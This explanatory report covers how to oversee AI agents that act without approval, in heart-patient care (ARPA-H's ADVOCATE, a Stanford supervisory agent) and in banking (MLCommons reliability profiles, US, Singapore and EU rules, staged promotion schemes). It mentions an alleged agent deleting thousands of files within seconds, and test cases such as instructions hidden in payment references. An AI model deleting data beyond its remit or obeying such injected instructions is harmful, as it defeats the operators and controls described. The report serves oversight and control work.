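The US government is funding an attempt to build agents that treat heart patients between appointments. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) announced the program, ADVOCATE, on 13 January (American Hospital Association, 2026). The agents would schedule appointments, give advice on diet, and write and change prescriptions. BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) describes the clinical work as tasks a cardiologist could do by phone, such as increasing a medication dose.

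ARPA-H has awarded contracts to Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc for competing clinical agents. Updoc plans to separate the part of its agent that talks to patients from the part that authorizes treatment. Clinicians will write rules, and software will check every proposed action against those rules before it takes effect.

Stanford University is building a supervisory agent to watch the clinical agents after deployment. It will check their recommendations in three stages, each of which uses more computing than the last:

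1. A filter looks for unusual cases.
2. Fixed rules screen for known problems.
3. A research agent audits individual claims and gives reasons that a person can inspect.

This should take much less work than fully auditing every recommendation, but its safety depends on which recommendations the early stages pass on. If they pass on only flagged cases, a harmful recommendation that looks ordinary and breaks no rule will never reach the auditor. If each of the first two stages passes on 90% of the harmful recommendations it receives, only 81% will reach the auditor.

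ARPA-H wants the supervisor to detect unsafe recommendations in real time, but the announcement doesn't specify whether the supervisor could hold a prescription until the audit finishes. Without that power, the supervisor couldn't replace a clinician's approval.

The program's manager, Haider Warraich, expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the clinical agents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. The supervisor must also work for other diseases, so developers can't rely only on rules about heart drugs.

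ADVOCATE is still in development and has no published patient results. Its budget is $62.7 million over four years. The clinical teams must apply for FDA authorization within 24 months of receiving their contracts, and ARPA-H plans to drop some teams after the first year. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, will run the agents in shadow mode and in randomized trials under ordinary clinical conditions. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the program independently. This addresses one weakness of Utah's early results, in which the company's own physicians judged its agent.

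### The FDA's position

The FDA does not yet have a complete framework for patient-facing agents that treat people autonomously. ARPA-H plans to work with the agency on one throughout the ADVOCATE program. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said the program would be critical "as we think about continuous ongoing monitoring of autonomous clinical AI". His statement shows the agency's interest in monitoring, but it doesn't set out what a company must monitor or when an agent may act without approval. The FDA also appears to have decided not to intervene in Utah, but that doesn't amount to authorizing the agent there.

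Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA and a company agree in advance on software changes that the company may make after its device is authorized. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that this suits planned and limited changes better than unexpected shifts in the behaviour of systems built on large general-purpose models. For example, a plan could cover adapting software that reads scans to a new type of scanner. A plan for replacing the language model in a prescription agent would be harder to write, because the new model might ask different questions or interpret the same answer differently.

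The FDA's newer guidance covers a device's whole life, including its use after authorization. But Yang and colleagues point out that conventional monitoring relies on reports of distinct harmful events, while clinical AI may get worse gradually. An agent that slowly became less thorough in asking about side effects might cause no reportable event for months.

### Is the implantable defibrillator a precedent?

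Doctors already trust implantable cardioverter-defibrillators to treat patients without someone approving each treatment. The device monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers treatment, such as an electric shock, when the rhythm meets programmed criteria. Modi (2026) argues in *Beyond Terminator Narratives* that doctors accepted these devices because they had clear safety limits, even though detection was never perfect. Clinicians can program the criteria, arrange treatments in steps, override the device, and read its stored records to see what it detected and did.

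An agent could have similar controls. A clinic might let the agent raise the dose of a single heart drug by one step when recent blood pressure and laboratory results fall within fixed limits, and require approval for anything else. The harness would record every value it checked.

Defibrillators also had stronger evidence behind them, since large randomized trials tested them before doctors began to implant them widely as a preventive treatment. Modi notes that hospitals introduce many clinical AI systems after retrospective studies and a staged rollout, without a randomized trial showing that patients do better. He concludes that monitoring after deployment is especially important for such systems. That is reasonable, but monitoring doesn't replace a comparison group. A clinic could see that few of its agent's patients went to hospital and still not know whether ordinary care would have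 done as well.

The comparison is much weaker for an agent that converses and plans. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) describes agents that follow a patient over time, break a goal into tasks and coordinate work across a clinic. Engineers can test a defibrillator's criteria by replaying recorded heart rhythms, but they can't test a conversation as easily, because if a new version of the agent asks a different question, the old transcript won't contain the patient's reply.

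Errors are also easier to notice with a defibrillator than with a clinical agent. A conscious patient who receives an unnecessary shock will feel it, and the device keeps a record. If an agent fails to ask about a symptom, the patient and the clinic may not notice the error.

The need for autonomy also differs. A patient in cardiac arrest can't wait for a doctor to approve a shock, but most patients who need their blood pressure medication changed can wait a few hours. An autonomous agent may still be worthwhile for people who can't see a doctor for months, though having a remote physician approve the agent's proposals might give them much of the same benefit.

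Of the designs in ADVOCATE, Updoc's seems closest to a defibrillator because fixed rules control what the agent may do. But those rules depend on the facts the agent collects. If a patient reports dizziness but the agent records none, a rule that permits a higher dose for patients without dizziness will approve the increase.

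## What must a financial firm show before an agent acts without approval?

Utah told prescription companies how many cases physicians must review before an agent can advance. US bank regulators have set no such number for an agent that closes fraud alerts or pays invoices. A bank must decide what evidence is enough and may later have to defend that decision to an examiner.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard way to present the evidence. The September working draft comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Hsu used to run the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States. An Agent Reliability Profile covers one deployment with a named owner and a particular model version, harness, set of tools, credentials and operating environment. A bank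 would need two Profiles if it ran the same product with read-only credentials in a test system and with full credentials in production.

### What the Profile claims

Each Profile claims that an agent works reliably within a stated boundary, which the draft writes as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*<sup>+</sup>, *A*<sup>−</sup>, *C*)

*D* is the deployment and *T* is its autonomy tier. *O* is the operational design domain, the setting in which the agent is meant to work. *A*<sup>+</sup> and *A*<sup>−</sup> list the classes of action the agent may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls around the agent. The finished Profile adds the evidence, pass-or-fail conditions called floors, the conditions under which the claim expires, and the issuer's signature.

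Each part of the claim can fail a test. For example, the action part fails if the agent's credentials let it release a payment that *A*<sup>−</sup> forbids, even if it has never tried to.

The five tiers differ in what the agent does and in who takes over when it can't continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the task | Not applicable |
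| T1 | Helps with single actions, each started by a person | The person, who is already in charge |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps; a person approves every material action | The person, at any time |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a set trigger occurs | A person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time; software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by entering a tested safe state; a person hears afterwards |

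A sixth label, U, applies to agents whose limits or fallback nobody has specified. Under the draft, a bank should fix or suspend such an agent, or formally accept a high risk.

An agent's tier depends on what staff do as well as how the bank configured the software. To claim T2, the bank needs evidence from its approval log, and perhaps from planted errors, that reviewers really check proposals. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3 under the draft. That classification accurately describes how the agent is operating, but it doesn't justify operating it that way, because the bank has never tested the handoffs on which T3 depends. The bank should restore proper review or suspend the agent until it has tested them.

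Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a lower-tier T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable. For example, an agent has no working fallback if it escalates hard cases to a queue that nobody reads.

The operational design domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases, from customer service chat to margin calls. An agent must also recognize when a request falls outside its domain. A market research agent, for instance, should refuse to take part in a margin call.

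### Twelve classes of action

| Class | Examples | Can the bank reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions, read case files | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Score or reconcile data | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo or an email | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Propose closing a case, escalate it | Fully |
| A5 Write internally | Add case notes, open a ticket | Yes |
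| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | With difficulty |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, place a hold | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software | No, and it can add to other risks |
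| A12 Delegate | Create another agent, give it credentials | It extends what the agent can do |

The order is only a rough guide to risk. A £5 refund and a £5 million wire are both in A9, so the controls have to set the limit on the amount. Reading appears harmless only because the draft leaves data theft out of the scale and records the sensitivity of the data separately. Closing a case is easy to reverse on a computer, but if the alert was about stolen money, the money may be gone by the time anyone reopens the case.

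Agents working together can also do things that none could do alone. If one agent retrieves account details, another prepares a transfer and a third submits it, the bank must assess the group as a single system that moves funds.

### Six layers of control

| Layer | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| Model | Writes a plan before acting, flags irreversible steps, refuses work outside its scope |
| Tool | Minimal credentials, caps on the value and number of transactions, dangerous tools left out |
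| Harness | Approval steps, logs, a way to interrupt a run, limits on time and spending |
| Environment | Separation from production systems, restricted network access, rollback |
| Between agents | Separate credentials, limits on delegation and on how far a failure can spread |
| Control plane | Registration of agents and tools, evaluation before release, staged updates |

The fifth layer applies only to systems with several agents, and the sixth to platforms on which a bank's staff build their own agents. The draft lists 55 controls across the six layers, and a Profile records which of them are present, how the bank has configured them and how anyone checked. Checking the configuration as well as the policy can reveal, for example, that an agent with read-only access under the written policy has a credential that lets it change records.

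### Who has tested the claim, and when it expires

The draft has three levels of assurance. For a Level 1 Profile, the bank compiles its own documents and settings, and the named owner signs the result, but nobody runs the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent in the bank's own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor does the testing there. A separate label marks agents that an assessor has also run through a shared set of hidden scenarios. Those results allow comparisons between banks but are weaker evidence of how the agent behaves in any one bank's live systems.

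Each of the four axes (tier, domain, actions and controls) has its own level, and the weakest sets the headline:

*L*<sub>headline</sub> = min(*L<sub>T</sub>*, *L<sub>O</sub>*, *L<sub>A</sub>*, *L<sub>C</sub>*)

Suppose an independent firm has tested an agent's domain, actions and controls, but the bank's only evidence that staff review the agent's proposals is a policy document. The Profile is Level 1, so the bank can't use an impressive security test to distract from an approval step that nobody has examined. The overall level measures the quality of the evidence rather than the agent, so an agent that barely passes an independent test can have a Level 3 Profile, while an excellent agent that nobody has tested has Level 1.

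A failed floor blocks the Profile however good the agent's average results are. Even after a bank has issued one, any of these changes would normally void it:

- moving into a new domain
- adding a class of action with greater consequences
- removing a critical control
- new access or a new owner
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other
- a change to the model or harness that could alter the behaviour the bank tested

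Both of the draft's worked examples also expire after one month, even if nothing has changed.

A platform shared by several agents has its own Profile, which states the most that any agent on it can do. This saves repeated testing, but a single breach of the platform's limits voids the Profile of every agent that relies on it. A bank with hundreds of such agents would need a plan for doing their work by hand at short notice.

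### An agent that closes low-scoring alerts

Banks run software that flags transactions that may involve money laundering, and most of the alerts turn out to be innocent. An analyst looks into each one, then closes it or escalates it for possible reporting to the authorities. In one of the draft's worked examples, a T2 agent investigates retail alerts and recommends what to do, but may not close them. Elsewhere, the draft's example of T3 is an agent in trade surveillance that closes low-scoring alerts itself. Combining the two gives this boundary for an invented bank:

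| | T2: an analyst approves every closure | T3: the agent escalates only some alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Retail alerts in one country about rapid movement of funds or structuring (splitting deposits to avoid reporting limits) | The same |
| Permitted | Read, analyse, draft and recommend; close an alert once an analyst approves | The same, but close low-scoring alerts without approval |
| Prohibited | File reports, freeze accounts, contact customers or third parties | The same, plus closing higher-scoring alerts |
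| Main controls | Approval step, read-only customer data, full log | Automatic escalation triggers, a daily cap on closures, random checks afterwards, a tested off switch |
| Fallback | The analyst reviewing the proposal | An analyst who takes over the escalated alert |

The T2 column already goes further than the draft's example, because this agent can close alerts once someone approves. That intermediate stage is useful because if the bank gave the agent the power to close alerts and removed the approval requirement on the same day, it would struggle to tell which change had caused a problem.

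Before moving to T3, the bank should establish that its analysts have actually been checking the T2 proposals. It also has to measure the agent's accuracy in a way that isn't dominated by innocent alerts. If one low-scoring alert in 200 is truly suspicious, an agent that closed every alert unread would be right 99.5% of the time.

Even a large random sample of low-scoring alerts may contain too few suspicious ones to show how often the agent misses them. If analysts reinvestigate 3,000 low-scoring alerts and find that the agent would have wrongly closed none, the firm can be 95% confident that wrong closures make up at most 0.1% of such alerts. But only about 15 of the 3,000 would have been suspicious, so the agent could still be missing up to 18% of suspicious alerts. To lower that limit to 5%, the agent would have to correctly escalate all 59 alerts in a sample of suspicious ones. A random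 sample would need almost 12,000 alerts to include that many.

Replaying old low-scoring alerts that led to a report would be quicker. It also works better for this agent than for one that interviews patients, because this agent mostly reads stored records, which the old case still contains. But analysts caught all these cases, so they are probably easier than the ones analysts miss. The bank should therefore use both methods, and the analysts who reinvestigate alerts should not see the agent's recommendation first.

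T3 also depends on the handoff from the agent to a person. Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the agent escalates the right cases, how long a person takes to respond and then to get proper control, what information that person receives, and what the agent does in the meantime. If the agent correctly escalates an alert about fast-moving money on a Friday evening but nobody opens it until Monday, the money may already be gone.

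The bank then needs to test situations that ordinary alerts rarely contain. It could give the agent a case with signs of sanctions evasion, which is outside its domain, or hide an instruction in a payment reference. It could also make the transaction database return nothing, since the agent might conclude that nothing suspicious happened. Testers should also try to file a report with the agent's credentials, exceed the daily cap and switch the agent off halfway through a case. Under the draft's floors for alert triage, one invented fact in a written explanation is a failure, even if the other explanations are accurate.

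Removing the approval step removes a critical control, so the T2 Profile would no longer apply and the bank would have to issue a new one. The T3 Profile would become void if the agent moved to a new model version, began covering another country or alerts about terrorist financing, or received a credential that can freeze accounts. The bank should also watch for changes in the software that scores the alerts. If someone retunes it, alerts that previously scored in the middle range may score low, and the agent would start closing cases it had never handled alone, even though nobody had changed the agent.

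The one-month expiry is hard to reconcile with the sample sizes. A bank with 5,000 low-scoring alerts a month would need more than two months to collect 12,000. It would have to carry older results forward, which is reasonable only if nothing relevant has changed.

### Who grants the authority

The Profile describes an agent's authority and provides a way to test it, but the firm decides whether to grant that authority. In the invented bank, about 25 of the low-scoring alerts each month are suspicious, and an agent that missed 5% of them would miss about one a month. A risk committee might accept that if the bank's analysts, measured in the same way, miss more. The draft doesn't specify what miss rate is tolerable, how quickly someone must take over an escalated case or what level of assurance each tier requires. Two banks with nearly identical Profiles could therefore reach opposite decisions.

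The proposal also has no record of use. The draft contains no completed Profile of a real agent and no evidence that agents with Profiles fail less often. Its first test of success is only that two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. The team would stop at the next phase if Profiles proved too expensive or didn't help anyone make decisions.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that banks have an incentive to classify their agents favourably and that Levels 1 and 2 rely on self-assessment. A Profile doesn't cover fairness or cybersecurity, so an agent that handles alerts could pass every test in it and still escalate people of some nationalities far more often than their conduct justified.

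### US rules and examinations

The main US guidance on banks' models doesn't apply to AI agents. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April, replacing guidance from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

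In the alert example, the exclusion means that the guidance covers a conventional statistical model that scores alerts, but not an agent that reads the score and closes the alert. This difference matters less because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies also said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. Banks' ordinary duties to manage risk still apply in the meantime.

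Hsu and colleagues wrote in September that SR 26-2 had left a gap in supervisors' expectations. On 4 November, the OCC (2026) partly filled it with a framework for its examiners. The framework suggests that banks could apply stronger controls where failure would do more harm. It bases risk on the consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and how closely people oversee it, not on how advanced the technology is. By that standard, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

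*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the framework's two forms of human control. A human in the loop gives prior approval, while a human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. T2 fits the first description. T3 doesn't automatically fit the second, because an analyst who sees only the alerts that the agent escalates isn't monitoring the ones it closes. A bank would need someone to monitor the closed alerts too before it could describe its T3 agent as having a human on the loop.

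The framework also suggests that banks should monitor for rare, harmful events as well as average performance. For more autonomous systems, a bank may document and test how it would contain a failure, suspend the agent and recover. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards or supervisory expectations for banks.

Examiners can still ask banks about their use of AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that regulators had begun raising AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes,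 2026) cited six unnamed people who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. A bank will find these questions easier to answer if it has a clear account of what its agent may do and evidence that the agent's limits work, even if no rule requires either.

### Singapore's checks on each action

Singapore has gone further in specifying what should happen when an agent acts. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), financial institutions and technology companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for agents that can act on their own, for instance by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

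Before an action takes effect, the system checks the agent's identity and delegated authority, the firm's controls and the relevant risk thresholds. A "disposition engine" then decides what to do. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* lists the four possible outcomes as deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. The system records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

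For the alert agent, a bank might set the engine to close a low-scoring alert automatically, escalate one that involves a politically exposed customer and deny any attempt to file a report. The engine could confirm that the agent had authority to close an alert, but not whether closing it was right, unless the bank added a check on the substance of the decision. Hsu and colleagues describe the Profile and runtime controls as two halves of one mechanism. The Profile sets the boundary, the runtime controls enforce it, and their logs provide evidence of whether the Profile is still accurate.

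Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't signal future requirements. MAS's supervisory expectations are in separate draft guidelines on AI risk management, which also cover agents. The public consultation on those guidelines closed on 31 January 2026 (Ang and Samynathan, 2026, in *Fintech 2026*).

### The UK and the EU

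British and European authorities have mostly applied existing rules to AI. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan new rules specifically for AI and pointed to existing ones, including a duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles on model risk apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. As published, the principles don't exclude generative AI, so a large British bank may have to treat an agent as a model where an American bank would not.

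In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has since January 2025 required financial firms to manage and test their technology, which includes any agents they use. Firms must also report serious incidents and control the risks from suppliers. The AI Act classifies credit scoring systems as high-risk, but not systems that detect financial fraud. In November 2025, the European Banking Authority reported no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking law, and saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

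The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, is more specific. It lets firms automate decisions but requires meaningful human intervention when they decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or how closely to scrutinize one. Closing an alert isn't on that list, but a bank would still need to be careful if its agent's closures in practice determined which customers got a closer look.

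These rules make someone responsible for the agent and require the bank to control it, but they let the bank decide when the agent no longer needs approval. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Banks Are Embracing AI*, reports that besides accuracy, US and European regulators are examining cybersecurity safeguards and whether banks could recover from a serious disruption.

### What Knight Capital's loss taught regulators

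Financial firms have let software trade without approval for decades, and one of its worst failures is well documented. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty trading. The order that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued against it in October 2013 explains how it happened:

1. Knight wrote new code for the system that sent customers' orders to the market. The code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never removed it.
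2. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. No second technician checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.
3. When trading opened, orders with the reused setting started Power Peg on that server. Because of a change to the code in 2005, Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete, so it kept on trading.
4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That started Power Peg on those servers too.

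The system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Before the market opened, it had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The account in which the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

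A Level 1 Profile based only on Knight's documents would have listed the $2 million limit as a control. Trying to exceed that limit in a Level 2 test would have shown that trading continued. Comparing the software on all eight servers would have revealed the missing code. Knight's attempted repair is also a reason to rehearse a rollback before relying on one.

The US market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes before they reach an exchange. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case it brought under the rule. Knight had written limits and procedures, so a bank shouldn't assume that writing the right ones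 is enough to protect it.

EU standards for algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, require a firm to set limits on a new algorithm before using it. These limits cover the number of financial instruments the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the markets it can use. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders.

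A bank could copy much of this. Its alert agent might at first close only one type of alert, up to 50 a day, while a team that gains nothing from the agent's success monitors it. A kill function would stop further closures and reopen recent ones but, as in trading, couldn't undo what had already happened outside the bank.

The five-second alert is harder to copy for an agent that closes a bank's alerts. A runaway trading program quickly builds up positions that a computer can compare with a limit, but a wrongly closed alert looks like a correctly closed one, and the bank may not learn of the mistake for months, if at all. Real-time monitoring would catch an agent that closed 500 alerts in an hour, but people would have to reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts to find an agent that closes one suspicious alert a month.

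### Card-fraud systems

Hsu and colleagues use card-fraud software, which approves or declines payments within milliseconds, as their example of T4. It is a good precedent for letting software act without approval, but its job is much simpler than an agent's. It receives data in a fixed form and chooses from a few responses under preset rules. It can't decide to query another database, write to a customer or try a different tool when the first one fails.

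The payment agent's mistakes are also discovered more often. A customer whose payment it wrongly declines can complain or use another card, and one whose card a thief has used will usually dispute the charge. With so many payments, the bank soon has enough disputes to estimate even a low error rate. This feedback is incomplete, because the bank often can't tell whether a declined payment was fraudulent. But it is far better than what the alert agent would get, since a money launderer whose alert the agent closes has no reason to report the mistake.

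The comparison is closer when the agent's final action is equally narrow. A bank could let an agent investigate a suspicious card payment by any method but allow it only one action, a temporary hold that expires after a few hours unless a person extends it. A wrong hold could still leave a customer unable to pay for a hotel room, so the bank would have to count those errors too.

### What banks report about their agents

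Several financial firms have published large numbers about their use of agents, which Hsu and colleagues cite:

| Firm | What it reports | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| BNY | 20,000 employees building agents; more than 125 live uses of AI | A case study published by OpenAI, whose technology it uses |
| DBS | Agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees | The bank's own news release |
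| Stripe | More than 1,300 code changes a week written by agents and merged after human review | The company's own post |

These figures are the companies' own claims. They measure activity, and none is an error rate. BNY's 125 uses are of AI in general, so some may not involve agents. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating banks' claims about AI adoption sceptically because there is no clear definition and no agreed way to measure the return.

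The figures also provide little evidence about acting without approval, because DBS's agents produce drafts and people review the code from Stripe's agents before it is merged. The draft's classification puts those actions in classes A3 and A5, well below moving funds.

Measured results from banks are much scarcer. The Vietnamese bank's shadow-mode test, one of the few with published errors, covered only 29 customers. Even one more simple figure would help for the larger deployments. Stripe's total, for example, does not show how many changes reviewers rejected or how many merged changes engineers later had to reverse.

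## In what order should monitoring and wider authority be introduced?

Banks publish how much their agents do far more often than how often the agents are wrong, so an operator that wants to drop an approval step usually has to collect the evidence itself. It could build the monitoring first and widen the agent's authority later, or widen the authority and see what happens. The argument for monitoring first has four premises:

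1. An operator should give an agent only as much authority and autonomy as evidence about its behaviour supports.
2. That evidence comes from observing the agent, and nobody can collect it afterwards if the harness didn't record it.
3. Some of the harm that agents cause is irreversible, so withdrawing authority later doesn't repair it.
4. Observation prevents harm only if a person or a program can stop the agent in time.

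An operator should be able to observe and stop an agent's actions before widening the agent's authority over anything that could do irreversible harm.

Khan and Kumar K S defend the second premise by arguing that an operator can't add the records after granting autonomy, because nobody can reconstruct events that a log missed or discarded. The fourth premise has support from robotics. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends giving every monitored condition a threshold, a response, a deadline for that response and someone with the authority to resolve the problem.

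A good record is necessary for wider authority but not sufficient. Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that such a record shows an agent is likely to use its authority well, but not that it would resist a prompt injection. An agent that has correctly paid 10,000 genuine invoices may never have received a forged instruction. Zhang and Zhang propose that the user also set, at the start, an upper limit on the agent's authority that later performance cannot raise.

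The third premise limits the scope of the conclusion. An operator that can easily undo everything an agent does has much less reason to wait before extending the agent's authority.

### Five stages

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | What must already be able to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records, on test cases | Whether someone can reconstruct a run; which tools and credentials the agent can reach | Whether its decisions are right in live cases | A way to end a run and cancel the agent's credentials |
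| Shadow mode | How its decisions compare with those of staff | What happens after an action takes effect | A tested block on every route to live systems |
| Prior approval | Whether its tools work in live systems; whether reviewers catch planted errors | How it performs when nobody filters its proposals | A harness that holds each action and denies it if nobody responds |
| Full retrospective review | Its unfiltered error rate; how long staff take to find and undo a mistake | Harm that appears only after the review | Automatic checks before each action, caps, rollback and a way to suspend the agent |
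| Sampled review | Common errors and gradual changes | Most rare errors | All of the above, plus automatic demotion and staff who can take over |

Suppose a bank wants an agent to refund card fees that customers dispute. In shadow mode, the bank can learn that the agent would refund fees that staff refuse. It can't learn how the agent handles a slow payments system, because the agent never calls that system. Under prior approval, the refund tool actually runs, and the bank may discover that the agent repeats a call after a timeout and pays the customer twice. Retrospective review can reveal changes in customer behavior. For example, once refunds arrive within seconds, people may start sharing the wording that gets them.

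All monitoring should stay in place as each later stage removes some human decisions. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) keeps monitoring, audit records and rollback at all four of its stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act within policy limits. The paper uses a customer service email agent as an illustration but doesn't test the idea.

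A stop button is enough only if the agent acts slowly enough for a person to react. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that speed. Someone who needed 20 seconds to notice and press a button would have lost more than 9,000 files. Before operators stop requiring prior approval, the harness therefore has to be able to stop the agent without a person, for instance by allowing no more than 20 deletions in a run. Operators should also rehearse stopping the agent in the middle of a run, to measure how long it keeps acting and check whether queued actions still go through.

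### How published schemes promote an agent

Utah's phases follow the later part of this order, moving from prior approval to full retrospective review and then to retrospective review of a sample. Other schemes include more detail on what an agent must do to advance.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give each of an agent's skills its own tier. An agent might send appointment reminders alone, for example, while a person still approves its letters to patients. For each skill, the agent at first only observes, then drafts in a sandbox, then makes proposals that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The operator divides the agent's outputs into windows, *W*, of equal size and calculates the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. Entering the sandbox takes only a person's permission. After that, a skill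 moves up a tier if and only if

ρ(*W<sub>t</sub>*) < ρ(*W*<sub>*t*−3</sub>) ∧ ρ(*W<sub>t</sub>*) ≤ τ ∧ *Q* ∧ *H*

The correction rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed limit τ. *Q* requires a set share of outputs to pass an automatic quality check, and it applies only if the operator has a validated scorer. *H* requires a person to have authorized the promotion.

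The first condition is a poor test. An agent that has needed no corrections would never qualify, because it can't have fewer than zero. The condition would also often be met by an agent that isn't improving. With a constant correction rate of 5%, a window of 100 outputs will by chance have fewer corrections than an earlier one about 44% of the time. The limit τ matters more, but Weber and Taneja don't propose a value for it.

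Their scheme also moves the agent straight from needing prior approval to acting alone, without a period in which someone reviews every action afterwards. In the top tier, people intervene only in exceptional cases, so they will make fewer corrections even if the agent gets no better. The correction rate therefore becomes a less reliable trigger for demotion just when the operator needs it most. The pilot didn't cover promotion or demotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one language model writing answers and another grading them. Teaching the agent a professional's methods raised its average score from 0.717 to 0.957.

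*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) provides the best evidence from live use. It describes agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. The agents have five trust levels: advising, acting with prior approval, acting with retrospective review, acting alone on approved kinds of fault, and revising their own procedures. To be promoted, an agent must achieve good results over a minimum period on each of five measures: success rate, time to fix a fault, unnecessary or wrong actions, rollbacks, and how often people overrule it.

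The agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without help and cut the time to fix them from hours to minutes. In fewer than 5% of cases, they acted when no action was needed, and Malik reports that none of these mistakes affected customers. But the paper doesn't give the number of faults, the thresholds or the length of the minimum period. The system also requires every action to be reversible and blocks any action whose failure could affect too many services. These results are encouraging for reversible repairs but weak evidence about settled payments. The top level is also hard to reconcile with promotion on evidence, because an agent that rewrites its procedures is no longer quite the same as when it earned its record.

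Khan and Kumar K S propose five levels of authority for coding agents, with a gate before each one. An agent may hand back edits without approval of each step only if every claim that work is finished has independent proof or carries a warning, and the records contain no leaked passwords. Several agents may build on one another's work only if at least 95% of claims have proof. In the sessions they studied, only 42.2% of the to-do items ticked off after editing had proof, so that agent would fail this gate. Nobody has yet used the gates to grant authority, and the prototype can't tell a passed check from a failed one.

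Shajari treats authority as the set of requests an agent may make, rather than as a level. Any change that permits even one new request must satisfy the operator's promotion rule, even if the change reduces the agent's authority in other ways. For example, a bank that halves an agent's payment limit but lets it pay new suppliers has still given it new authority.

Shajari's tests used a simulated broker. Under one policy, when the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade live. It regained both when the market returned to normal. A second policy, given the same evidence, left the agent with live trading and a $5,000 limit, so the agent's authority depended on the policy as well as the evidence. Shajari didn't test starting an agent at a low level of authority and then promoting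 it.

| Scheme | Who or what approves promotion | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | A person, once the measures pass | Too many corrections, or too much uncertainty about unfamiliar cases |
| Malik | The system, once every measure passes | Too many failures, either for one kind of fault or overall |
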